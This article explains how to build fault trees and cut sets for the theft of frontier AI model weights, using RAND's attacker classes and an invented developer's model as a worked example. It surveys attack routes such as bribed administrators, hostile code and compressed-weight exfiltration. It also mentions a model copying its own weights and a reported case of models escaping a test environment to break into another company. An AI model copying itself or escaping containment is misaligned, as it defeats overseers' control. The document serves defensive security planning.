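# Fault Trees and Cut Sets for Enumerating Threats to Frontier Model Weights

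## Why model weights are guarded and what a fault tree is

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how an unwanted event could happen. The analyst puts the event at the top of a diagram, writes its possible direct causes beneath it, repeats this for each cause, and stops at events that need no further breakdown. Engineers devised the method in the early 1960s for a missile programme, and the aircraft and nuclear industries later adopted it. Security analysts can also apply it to the unauthorised copying of a frontier AI model's weights. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a full copy of them can run the model.

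### What a copy is worth

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND singled out weights from the other assets an AI developer has to protect because weights combine the results of all the expensive inputs to training: computing power, data and improvements to the training method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

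A thief who copies the file pays none of this and needs only two other things. The first is computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The second is the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights' structure.

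The file does not contain everything the developer knows. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat the know-how behind training as a separate asset, though they note that the weights can reveal some of it. They also report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace holds, the computing bill a thief avoids falls to about an eighth within two years. A stolen model's commercial value therefore fades fairly quickly, though its capacity for harm may not fade at the same rate.

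The developer also cannot take a stolen copy back. A company that sells access over the internet can close an abusive customer's account because the model runs on machines the company controls, but a stolen copy runs on the thief's machines. Many safeguards offer little help at that point because they are often built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. RAND observes that once a model has been released to the public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies, and the same applies once a stolen model has been redistributed in this way.

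Frontier models take up terabytes, so moving one out of a building or across a network is slow and fairly conspicuous, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it. Most work with the weights does not require reading the whole file, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface in front of it. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are valuable and more practical to protect than other assets.

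### Attackers, defences and the record so far

How much protection model weights need depends on who might attack them. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker class of the same number. The table combines the attacker definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full, with a few of the measures RAND lists for each level.

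| Step | Attacker (OC) | Rough size of one operation | Typical measures at the matching level (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, best-effort encryption |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, sensitive access logged |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Copy-resistant interfaces, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
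| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network, eight layers |

The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and the highest security level is defined more tentatively than the one below it. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of its class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

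The leading developers are some way short of that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, but other evidence supports the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had conceded in August that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced government-backed hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

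SL3 is a defence against criminals and insiders. The next class of attacker has ten times as many people and as much money. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 operations of that kind a year, so a developer could face one without being any government's first priority. A spokesperson for Anthropic told the Israeli news site ynet that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. OpenAI described model security as one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to the Greek outlet Protothema.

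A poor rating is not evidence of a theft, and ynet noted that the Financial Times report contained no such evidence. As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, such as by getting into Microsoft's email systems. The lack of documented thefts may not be very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

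Two older leaks, sometimes mistaken for thefts, spread from copies that the developers had given to selected outsiders. RAND counts one clear case, and perhaps a second, of a leading model leaking beyond recall, and refers to press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared its model with researchers, and Mistral had shared its with early customers. No one had to defeat the defences of a company determined to keep its weights in-house, so the two cases provide little evidence of how well such defences would hold. They do support the point about recall, because neither company could get its model back.

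### How a fault tree works

A hallway with two lamps on one power supply is enough to show the parts of a fault tree. The unwanted event, or top event, is that the hallway is dark at night. Three things could contribute to it: the power fails, the first bulb burns out, the second bulb burns out. Written as an outline, the tree looks like this:

- Hallway is dark: OR
  - Power fails
  - Both bulbs are dead: AND
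    - First bulb burns out
    - Second bulb burns out

The three contributing events are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. The words OR and AND mark the gates, the logical links between an event and its causes. An OR gate needs at least one of the events below it, and an AND gate needs all of them. Each of the three events either happens or does not, which gives eight combinations. The hallway is dark in five of them, the four in which the power fails and the one in which the power stays on but both bulbs burn out. The formula "power fails OR (first bulb burns out AND second bulb burns out)" correctly gives whether the hallway is dark in all eight. Reliability engineers call such a formula the tree's structure function. It also shows the tree's two minimal cut sets, which are the power failure alone and the two burned-out bulbs together. Each set is enough to darken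 the hallway, but would not be if any event were removed from it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) adds a second kind of end point, the undeveloped event. The analyst stops there because the event matters too little or information is missing, and draws it as a diamond so that readers can see it was not analyzed further. A householder who knows nothing about the local grid might well mark "power fails" this way.

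The handbook also explains that the events under an AND gate jointly cause the event above it, while each event under an OR gate is a more specific version of the event above it. For example, a hallway that is dark because the power is out is one kind of dark hallway. If the entries under an OR gate look like a chain of causes, the analyst has probably left out an AND gate.

H. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis with A. Mearns so that the US Air Force could evaluate the launch control system of its Minuteman nuclear missile. Ericson's (1999) slides on the method's history date this to about 1961, while Boeing's undated booklet for its engineers, *Fault Tree for Safety*, and IEEE's overview, *Fault Tree Analysis*, give 1962. Dave Haasl of Boeing recognised the method's use for safety work in 1963, and the company applied it to the whole Minuteman system from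 1964. The first technical papers appeared at a conference in Seattle in June 1965. Boeing later adapted the method to aircraft, including its planned supersonic airliner.

Haasl also helped spread the method to nuclear safety. From 1975 he helped teach a course on system safety to more than 200 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and contractors, and the 1981 handbook, which he co-wrote, grew out of that course. The chemical and pharmaceutical industries also took up fault trees, which now have an international standard, IEC 61025.

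### Fault trees and attack trees

Computer security has its own version of the fault tree, called the attack tree, for cases where someone is trying to cause the outcome. A burglar who wants a hallway dark will compare the ways to darken it, whereas a bulb burns out by accident. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, put the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, joined by the same AND and OR. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) describes a structure function for attack trees too, which returns "true" exactly when a given attack reaches a given point in the tree. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of methods that combine the two diagrams, says they differ in the bottom row, where a fault tree has component failures and an attack tree has steps that an attacker takes.

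A fault tree is read differently when an attacker chooses which branch to follow. Suppose that reaching the fuse box takes the burglar five minutes and unscrewing a bulb takes two. An AND gate adds the times beneath it, so unscrewing both bulbs takes four minutes. An OR gate takes the shortest time, so the burglar chooses the bulbs and gets darkness in four minutes. Schneier's example is a safe whose owner an attacker can bribe for $20,000. Paying the owner better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because at that price the attacker can use threats instead. Strengthening one branch helps only until another becomes the easier choice. Schneier argued that the branches that matter also depend on the attacker, since bored graduate students will rarely resort to blackmail, while organised criminals may accept the risk of prison. RAND's OC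 classes distinguish between attackers in the same way for model weights.

An analysis of weight theft has to draw on each tradition. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, includes deliberate acts such as bribery and armed break-ins. It also includes misconfigured systems and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, which can arise without anyone intending harm. A fault tree can include both kinds, since Vesely and colleagues allow hardware failures, human errors and any other event that contributes to the top event. But the analyst has to remember that a person may be choosing among the branches.

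### Unknown probabilities and missing branches

Engineers usually go on to quantify a fault tree. The fourth step of Boeing's six-step procedure is to collect data from laboratory tests, operating records of similar components and, for human error, flight simulator sessions. Weight theft has no comparable data. There was no confirmed public case as of December 2025, so there is no frequency to calculate, and a figure for one attacker would not hold for another, or for the same attacker after the defender has changed something. The method still works because a fault tree is "not in itself a quantitative model", as Vesely and colleagues put it. In the hallway tree, we can identify the combinations of events that lead to the top event without knowing how often bulbs burn out.

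Missing branches are harder to deal with, because even the logical results depend on what the analyst thought to include. According to the handbook, a tree covers only the faults its author finds most credible. Schneier advised giving the tree to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary, and still expected that everyone might miss an attack. RAND calls its list "not exhaustive" and assumes that states have methods that security experts don't yet know about, because it found many cases in which states used a new kind of attack years or decades before others discovered it. Even the hallway tree leaves out the light switch. According to that tree, the hallway is lit whenever the power is on and both bulbs work, even if someone has turned off the lights.

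## Defining the event at the top of the tree

The results of the hallway tree also depend on how the top event is defined. Suppose the householder changes it from "the hallway is dark" to "at least one lamp is out". The wiring and the three basic events stay the same, but the structure function becomes "power fails OR first bulb burns out OR second bulb burns out". The top event now occurs in seven of the eight combinations instead of five. The two burned-out bulbs no longer form a minimal cut set, because either one is enough to cause the top event. A householder with a reliable power supply now needs two bulbs that never fail, instead of one, to prevent it.

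According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a wrongly defined top event makes the whole analysis wrong, and this happens "a surprising number of times". Some analysts never checked the wording with the people who had to act on the results. NASA advises writing down the criteria for the event, starting with what counts as success. Its example is a cooling system that needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours. The system has failed if two pumps don't start or don't run that long, which anyone can check by timing them. "Unauthorised copy of the weights" does not yet have criteria this clear.

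### A definition in five parts

Take an invented developer, Fernhill, whose frontier model, Heron, fills two terabytes. Fernhill's managers want to know how someone could steal Heron in the coming year, and they agree on this top event:

> During 2027, a usable copy of Heron's weights comes to exist outside the places and hands Fernhill has approved, whether by accident, through an attacker of class OC4 or below, or through Heron's own actions.

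The first term to define is "Heron", because one model usually has several versions. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign, generally groups together the versions that create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, equally advanced ones with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Fernhill likewise defines Heron to include the original model from training, the version its customers use and a research version without safeguards. A tree for the customer version alone would miss the research version, which a thief might well prefer.

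A copy is "usable" if its holder could bring it within 5% of Heron's scores on a fixed set of tests, for less than 1% of what Heron cost to train. These thresholds are a judgement, and another company might choose different ones. Requiring a usable copy also affects the cut sets. An encrypted backup isn't usable without its key, so that route needs two events: stealing the backup and obtaining the key. If the definition said only "a copy", stealing the backup would be enough.

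Approval covers places as well as people. An engineer approved to run Heron on a company server is not approved to keep it on a drive at home. The list of approved holders can also change suddenly. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. That order concerned access, but a government could also tell a developer to withdraw weights from a partner. Fernhill uses the current list and gives anyone removed from it a week to delete their copy.

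The tree also depends on what the analyst assumes about the first day of the period. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that hide inside a network, go undiscovered for years, so Fernhill allows for an intruder who is already inside on 1 January. If it assumed that its network was clean that day, the tree would leave this intruder out. Fernhill dates the event to the day the copy is complete, even if nobody notices until later.

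Which routes belong in the tree depends on the assumed adversary. Fernhill chose OC4, which covers the standard operations of leading state agencies and everything the lower classes can do. If it had chosen OC3, it would have excluded eight of RAND's 38 attack vectors, because the experts RAND consulted thought them likely infeasible for attackers at that level. The EU code's benchmark for non-state outside attackers closely matches the crime syndicates in OC3. Even at OC4, a reassuring result would not show whether Heron could survive a top-priority operation by a major power.

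### Cases that test the definition

A thief does not need the file exactly as Fernhill stores it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, provided the thief retrains the model afterwards. A small model compressed 16-fold lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. The retraining used about 0.01% as much data as the original training. Random weights retrained in the same way did no better than chance, so the ability must have come from the compressed weights. The upper end of the range is less certain for frontier models because it is based partly on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals.

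A compressed copy of this quality passes Fernhill's test, so its theft counts as the top event. If the event required an exact copy, some defences would look better than they are. For example, a limit on outgoing data that delays theft of the full file by 160 days would delay theft of a copy one-sixteenth the size by only ten. Theft of a fragment that fails the test does not count as the top event, and Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. Theft of a fragment can still appear lower in the tree, joined by an AND gate to the theft of the remaining parts.

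Distillation is harder to place because the imitator trains its own model on another model's answers, and no weights move. RAND's 2024 scope covers "theft, copying, or mimicry", and its list of attack vectors includes distillation. But Fernhill gives distillation a separate tree, because anyone with a customer account can start collecting answers. Including it in the main tree would add a short route that no protection of the weight files could close.

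Distillation can also succeed partially, so it is hard to define as a yes-or-no event. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from frontier models. It says outsiders can hardly measure how much ability such a campaign transfers. In July, senior US officials called the practice "stealing" after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model. But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* pointed out that it was unclear how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation. The drawback of giving distillation a separate tree is that Fernhill's managers have to look at both trees, because a good result for the weights doesn't show that the risk of imitation is low.

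Model extraction, also on RAND's list, stays in the main tree because a complete success would produce a usable copy. The attacker works out the actual weights from the model's answers. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that recovered a model's exact final layer, which is far less than a complete copy.

An intruder who runs Heron on Fernhill's own servers can use the model only until Fernhill cuts off access. This case also needs its own tree. If it counted as the top event, "gets in AND moves the weights out" would become just "gets in", and limits on outgoing data would appear useless. The second tree should take little extra work, because it can reuse the branches for getting in. The EU code's definition of exfiltration includes "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage, so a company that adopted this wording might have to count an intruder who had reached the weights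 but taken nothing.

A cloud company that runs Heron for Fernhill is an authorised holder, but the event still occurs if a hacker copies Heron from that company's servers. The Meta and Mistral leaks also began with copies held by approved outsiders. If the tree includes the cloud company, analysts must cover systems that Fernhill cannot fully inspect, and some of the events there will probably remain undeveloped. Leaving the company out amounts to assuming that its defences never fail. NASA advises analysts to show such assumptions on the tree so that someone can later replace them with a proper branch.

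A company can choose whether to include a government that compels access. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country stealing in secret. RAND adds that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries where the intelligence services have a history of such operations on their own soil. If Fernhill counted a lawful order from its own government, the tree would gain a one-event cut set that no lock or encryption could remove. If it ignored compulsion, the analysis could not help it decide which countries should host copies. Fernhill treats a lawful order at home as approval and pressure on its staff or partner by any other government as theft, though a company that distrusted its own government would choose differently.

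Heron might also copy itself to a machine nobody had approved. There might then be no thief, so Fernhill's definition refers to a copy that exists in the wrong place. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were apparently looking for the answer to a test question, not copying their own weights, but they got past a barrier meant to keep them off the internet. The EU code classes self-copying as an insider threat, and so does *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for the highest security level. Fernhill includes self-copying in its definition and can reuse many of the branches about human insiders. But RAND's classes describe attackers mainly by their people, time and money, so Fernhill has to decide separately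 what Heron could do.

### Three published scopes

Fernhill's event is close to the scope RAND chose in 2024, apart from distillation. Two publications from 2026 set out to protect other things.

| Publication | What it protects | Against what | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Weights of frontier models | Theft, copying or mimicry | OC1 to OC5 |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (July 2026) | Techniques and know-how for building AI ("algorithmic insights") | Theft, leakage or unauthorised replication | OC1 to OC5 |
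| Thiergart and colleagues (March 2026) | Selected frontier models, research and software, inputs, outputs | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Mainly OC5 |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights from their definition of an insight, and a fault tree for insights would look quite different from Fernhill's. An insight may exist in code, in documents and in several people's heads at once, and some are short enough to pass on in conversation. A test for a "usable copy" would be hard to write, and a list of every place that held one would never be complete. Because someone could learn some insights from the weights, protecting insights starts with suitable protection for the weights and adds further measures. The theft of Heron could therefore be one branch of a fault tree for the theft of Fernhill's methods.

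The SL5 Standard has the broadest scope of the three. It covers four kinds of asset and three objectives, allowing as many as twelve top events. The objectives are confidentiality (nobody unauthorised obtains an asset), integrity (nobody tampers with it) and availability (its owner can use it when needed). An attacker who poisons Heron's training data, for instance, violates integrity without copying anything. NASA would give such failures separate trees, just as it distinguishes losing a spacecraft from losing its crew or its mission. A broad scope covers more kinds of harm but takes more work, and it can change the security measures. In the SL5 Standard, for example, the choice of US government rules for secure buildings depends on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and the loss of research secrets.

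RAND's narrow scope suits a first tree because the asset is a file, and a developer can at least try to list every copy. This scope leaves sabotage and stolen know-how to other analyses.

### Listing the copies before drawing the tree

To identify where a theft could start, Fernhill needs an inventory of every place where Heron's weights exist, because the definition covers only what would count as a theft. Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and operators should similarly keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025).

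Training and serving customers are not the only work that needs the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also mention fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, and research into a model's inner workings. Fernhill's inventory has five entries:

| Place | Versions of Heron | Condition of the weights | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Original model and snapshots saved during training | Readable while in use | Fernhill |
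| Research cluster | Original model and version without safeguards | Readable while in use | Fernhill |
| Serving machines | Customer version | Readable while in use | Fernhill |
| Backup store | All versions | Encrypted, with keys kept elsewhere | Fernhill |
| Partner's cloud site | Customer version | Readable while in use | Cloud partner |

Some copies are easy to overlook. An engineer may have made one for an experiment and forgotten it, or a drive may be in transit between two sites. Searching the network for two-terabyte files would miss smaller copies. Brown and colleagues note that developers commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their full size, and a quarter-size Heron would take up only 500 gigabytes. Fernhill also has to ask each team and partner what they hold, and put a date on the inventory, because the next experiment may put a copy somewhere new.

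The inventory has to come before the tree because it supplies the first gate, and a place missing from the inventory will have no branch. A usable copy from any of the five places is enough for the top event, so the places go under an OR gate. Each has its own routes in, and protecting one does not protect the others. To get a usable copy from the backup store, an attacker must steal both the file and the key, but needing the key adds little protection if the same weights are readable on the research cluster. An analyst who started with the backup store and drew its branch in great detail could easily conclude that Heron was well protected.

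## Turning a list of attack methods into a tree

An analyst filling in the branches below the first gate of Fernhill's tree needs to know how a thief could get at the weights. The best-known public source is RAND's 2024 list of 38 attack vectors. The list cannot go directly into a fault tree because it does not record which methods are enough by themselves and which work only in combination.

### RAND's list of attack vectors

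RAND drew the list mainly from published literature and expert suggestions. It interviewed 32 people: 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, six national security officials who specialise in information security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists.

The researchers included a suggested method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. Several AI-specific methods are on the list because experts expected them to work, and a few advanced methods are there because experts said states had used them. Readers have to take these entries on trust. RAND left out attacks on AI systems that are unlikely to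 help anyone steal weights, such as poisoning the training data.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks an available update |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in encryption, deliberate backdoors |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong configuration, less secure extra copies |
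| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Model extraction, model distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, access to isolated networks |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Entering a data centre, armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion |

RAND's nine categories are "primarily for readability", and some overlap. Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies, is one of RAND's examples of running unauthorised code. But the attackers succeeded through targeted phishing, which belongs under social engineering, a different category. An analyst who made the nine categories the first branches of a tree would have to draw such an attack twice or choose a branch arbitrarily.

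RAND acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it considers the vectors one at a time. The experts scored each vector's feasibility for each class of attacker, which leaves out an attacker's ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together". The breach of the password company LastPass, for example, started with an old flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. That flaw clearly belongs on the list, but the list cannot show what else had to happen before the flaw did any damage.

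### Alternatives and joint steps

RAND counts a vector as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker needs other vectors to complete the theft. Putting all 38 vectors under one OR gate would therefore be wrong, because it would mean that bribing any employee is enough to steal the weights. A single AND gate would be even less accurate, because it would require the attacker to use every vector, including bribery, wiretapping and military takeover.

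Some vectors are alternatives. RAND gives the example of a company that has comprehensive security but has forgotten about a less secure copy of its weights. A thief can take that copy without defeating the protection around the other copies. RAND also warns that spending more on defending against one category of attack, such as unauthorised code, does not make up for gaps in another, such as physical access.

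Other steps have to occur together, often because the defender has arranged it that way. If one administrator can export the weights, an attacker needs to control only one account. If a second person has to approve the export, the attacker must also get past that person. This rule adds an AND gate to the tree, although the attacker's available methods haven't changed. A general list of methods can't show which steps must occur together, because that depends on how a particular company has set up its systems.

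### Building the tree from the top down

Fernhill's analysts divide the top event three times. They first divide it by where the stolen copy came from, which gives one branch for each place in the inventory. These branches are already under an OR gate. Within each branch, the analysts list the steps a thief must complete, which are to reach the copy, get it in readable form and carry it out. These steps usually go under an AND gate, since a thief who can read the weights but not remove them has no copy. The analysts then divide each step into the different ways someone could do it, which usually go under an OR gate.

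RAND's list of five environments is a useful check on the places: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and use on another organisation's premises. People work with the model in all five, so an analyst who relied on the list alone could overlook the backup store.

The events under a gate should be the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the event above it. This rule comes from a handbook by Vesely and colleagues, which NASA described in 2002 as the leading technical source on fault tree analysis.

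"Immediate" means going back one step at a time. In the handbook's example, a component, D, receives a signal and passes it on to E. If E gets no signal, either D never received it or D received it and failed to pass it on. An analyst who skips a step and writes only that nothing reached D leaves out the second branch. Fernhill would make the same mistake if it explained a copy leaving the research cluster by writing "a hacker broke in", because that omits the employee who was already inside.

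The analysts check that the causes are sufficient by supposing that all of them have occurred and asking whether the event above must follow. Under an OR gate, any one of them should be enough. Taking an encrypted backup drive is not sufficient, because the thief also needs the key. The analysts check that the causes are necessary by asking whether the event above could have happened another way. Someone could export weights with the approval of two people, but hostile code on the same machines might read the weights without anyone's approval, so the tree needs an OR gate with both routes under it.

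Defences enter the tree through the handbook's No Miracles Rule, under which the analyst assumes that equipment works normally unless the tree contains an event in which it fails. If a working limit on outbound data would stop a theft, the tree has to include the failure of that limit, joined by AND to the thief's other steps. The rule also keeps the analyst from relying on luck, so Fernhill cannot leave out a branch just because the thief's copying program might crash halfway through.

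A defence can also fail while working as designed. The handbook distinguishes a component that fails under conditions it was built for, one that fails under conditions it was not built for, and one that works properly but at the wrong time or on the wrong instruction. A limit on outbound data might have a software fault, receive a kind of traffic its designers never considered, or correctly carry out a wrong instruction to let more data through. If Fernhill writes "the limit fails", the phrase has to cover all three cases.

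The handbook also tells analysts to define every input to a gate before developing any of them further. An analyst who follows this rule cannot draw the backup store in detail before the research cluster has a branch.

Each event needs a full statement of what happens and when. *An ontological lens on attack trees* cites a published tree in which some events are called simply "Database" and "Workstation", so the reader has to guess what the attacker does to them. Fernhill writes "an attacker controls an administrator's account at some time in 2027". This wording covers an intruder who took over the account in 2026 and still has it, which "an attacker takes over an account in 2027" would not. Events in the middle of the tree also need names. Without them, a tree is unsuitable for reading from the top down, according to *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling*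 (2023).

### When to stop

Fernhill wants to use its tree to choose security measures, so it stops breaking down an event once it can assign a defence to it and more detail would not change the choice. For example, an attacker might guess an administrator's password, trick the administrator into revealing it or find it exposed somewhere. Requiring a physical security key at login would help in all three cases, so separate events would add little. The key would not help against a bribed administrator, so a full tree would probably show that case separately.

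*Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) uses a different stopping rule and continues until it reaches basic operations that the adversary can carry out. This suits someone planning a simulated attack. The drawback for a defender is that the bottom row changes with the assumed adversary, since an operation that is routine for a state agency may be impossible for an amateur. Some of the resulting events may also have no obvious defence.

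Fernhill's rule is hard to apply when nobody can think of a defence, or when the analysts do not know enough about a system to suggest one. Breaking the event down further may not help, so the analysts mark it as undeveloped and write down what information is missing.

### The Fernhill tree

Fernhill and its tree are invented, and the tree is far smaller than a real one would be. In this example, the training cluster, the research cluster and the serving machines have the same administrators, approval rule for exports and limit on outbound data, so one branch for "live systems" can cover all three. In a real company, these arrangements would probably differ between systems, and each system would need its own branch.

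- A usable copy of Heron exists outside the approved places and hands: OR
  - A copy leaves the live systems: AND
    - d: The limit on outbound data fails
    - Someone gets the weights in readable form: OR
      - Someone exports the weights with two approvals: AND
        - a: An attacker controls an administrator's account
        - b: A second approver, deceived or complicit, agrees to the export
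      - c: An attacker's code runs where the weights are readable
  - A copy comes from the backup store: AND
    - e: Someone takes a backup medium
    - Someone gets the key to the backup: OR
      - a: An attacker controls an administrator's account
      - k: Someone breaches the key-storage device
  - Undeveloped: a copy leaves the partner's cloud site
  - Undeveloped: someone works out the weights from Heron's answers
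  - Undeveloped: an employee puts a copy in the wrong place by mistake

It helps to read each gate aloud as a sentence. The top gate becomes "Heron gets out if a copy leaves the live systems, a copy comes from the backup store, or one of the undeveloped events occurs." The gates for the live systems become "A copy leaves if someone gets readable weights and the limit on outbound data fails. Someone gets readable weights through an export with two approvals or by running code where the weights are readable. The export goes ahead if an attacker controls an administrator's account and a second approver agrees."

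For the backup store, the sentence is "A usable copy results if someone takes a backup medium and gets the key." The sentence for the last gate is "Someone gets the key by controlling an administrator's account or by breaching the key-storage device." Anyone at Fernhill who knows the systems can check these sentences without knowing anything about fault trees. A listener might well object that an export needs two people but fetching a backup key needs only one. This is true of the invented company, and its managers may not have noticed it before.

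The limit on outbound data appears only in the live branch because a drive carried out of the building never crosses the network. In the backup branch, taking the medium covers both reaching the copy and carrying it out, and getting the key makes the copy readable. In the live branch, hostile code in the right place both reaches the weights and reads them. Analysts use the three questions to check that they have not forgotten a step, and one event may answer two of them.

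Heron's own actions fit into the same structure. If the model starts a program that copies its weights, the program counts as an attacker's code under event c. The limit on outbound data still has to fail before a copy gets out.

Every basic event has at least one relevant category in RAND's list, and RAND lists measures that would make the event harder to bring about. The matches below are judgement calls, and more than one measure would apply to most events.

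| Event | RAND categories with relevant methods | One measure RAND lists, with its security level |
|---|---|---|
| a: administrator's account | Compromising credentials, human intelligence | Physical security keys at login (SL2) |
| b: second approver | Human intelligence | Insider-threat programme (SL3) |
| c: attacker's code | Unauthorised code, supply chain | Minimal, trusted code around the weights (SL3) |
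| d: outbound limit | Bypassing the main security system | Hardware-enforced limit on output rate (SL4) |
| e: backup medium | Physical access, human intelligence | Guarded data centres (SL2) |
| k: key-storage device | Undermining access control, physical access | Dedicated devices for weights and related security data (SL3) |

The tree does not show how well any of these measures works. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on output, for example. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The analyst can include event d either way, because the only question is whether a thief has to get past the limit to obtain a copy.

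The structure function follows from the gates. Letters written side by side mean AND, and a plus sign means OR. The export with two approvals is ab, so someone gets readable weights if ab + c is true. The live branch also needs the outbound limit to fail, which gives d(ab + c). The backup branch is e(a + k). Joining the two branches gives

T = d(ab + c) + e(a + k)

where T is the top event. The plus sign is not ordinary addition. If a thief succeeds through both branches, T is simply true. Suppose that an attacker controls an administrator's account and deceives the second approver, but nothing else goes wrong. Then a and b are true and the other four events are false. The live branch is false because the outbound limit still works, and the backup branch is false because nobody has taken a backup medium, so T is false. If the outbound limit then fails as well, T becomes true.

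The letter a appears twice because it is the same event in both places. If the analysts had given it a new letter in the backup branch, the formula would treat one stolen account as two separate events. The six events have 64 possible combinations, and T is true in 36 of them. An analyst can still check them all by hand, but minimal cut sets describe the same result much more briefly.

Omitting the undeveloped events from the formula amounts to assuming that none of them occurs. Fernhill has a reason for leaving each one undeveloped: it can't inspect the partner's systems fully, nobody has publicly extracted a complete frontier model from its answers, and it has no record of how often staff misplace copies. But any of these events could still occur, and because each sits directly under the top OR gate, it could cause the top event even if all the defences in the formula worked.

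### Dividing the tree by attacker or by stage

Analysts often divide the same top event in other ways. In *Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees*, Paul (2014) drew on the risk assessment for Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, and found that security experts working on the same project built trees differently, which made the trees harder for others to read and maintain. *An ontological lens on attack trees* hypothesizes that two people who separately drew a tree for the same scenario would produce completely different trees. It attributes this to a lack of guidance on how to break a goal down. Agreeing on an order of questions before drawing should remove some of these differences, but not all.

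Dividing the tree first by attacker would duplicate branches, though managers may prefer it because "could a criminal gang steal Heron?" is a natural question. The tree would have separate branches for amateurs, criminals, insiders and state agencies. Each of RAND's classes can do everything the lower ones can, so the state agency's branch would repeat the criminal gang's, and someone who corrected one would have to remember to correct the other. The repetition also makes it harder to see that a single measure, such as a second approver, can work against several kinds of attacker.

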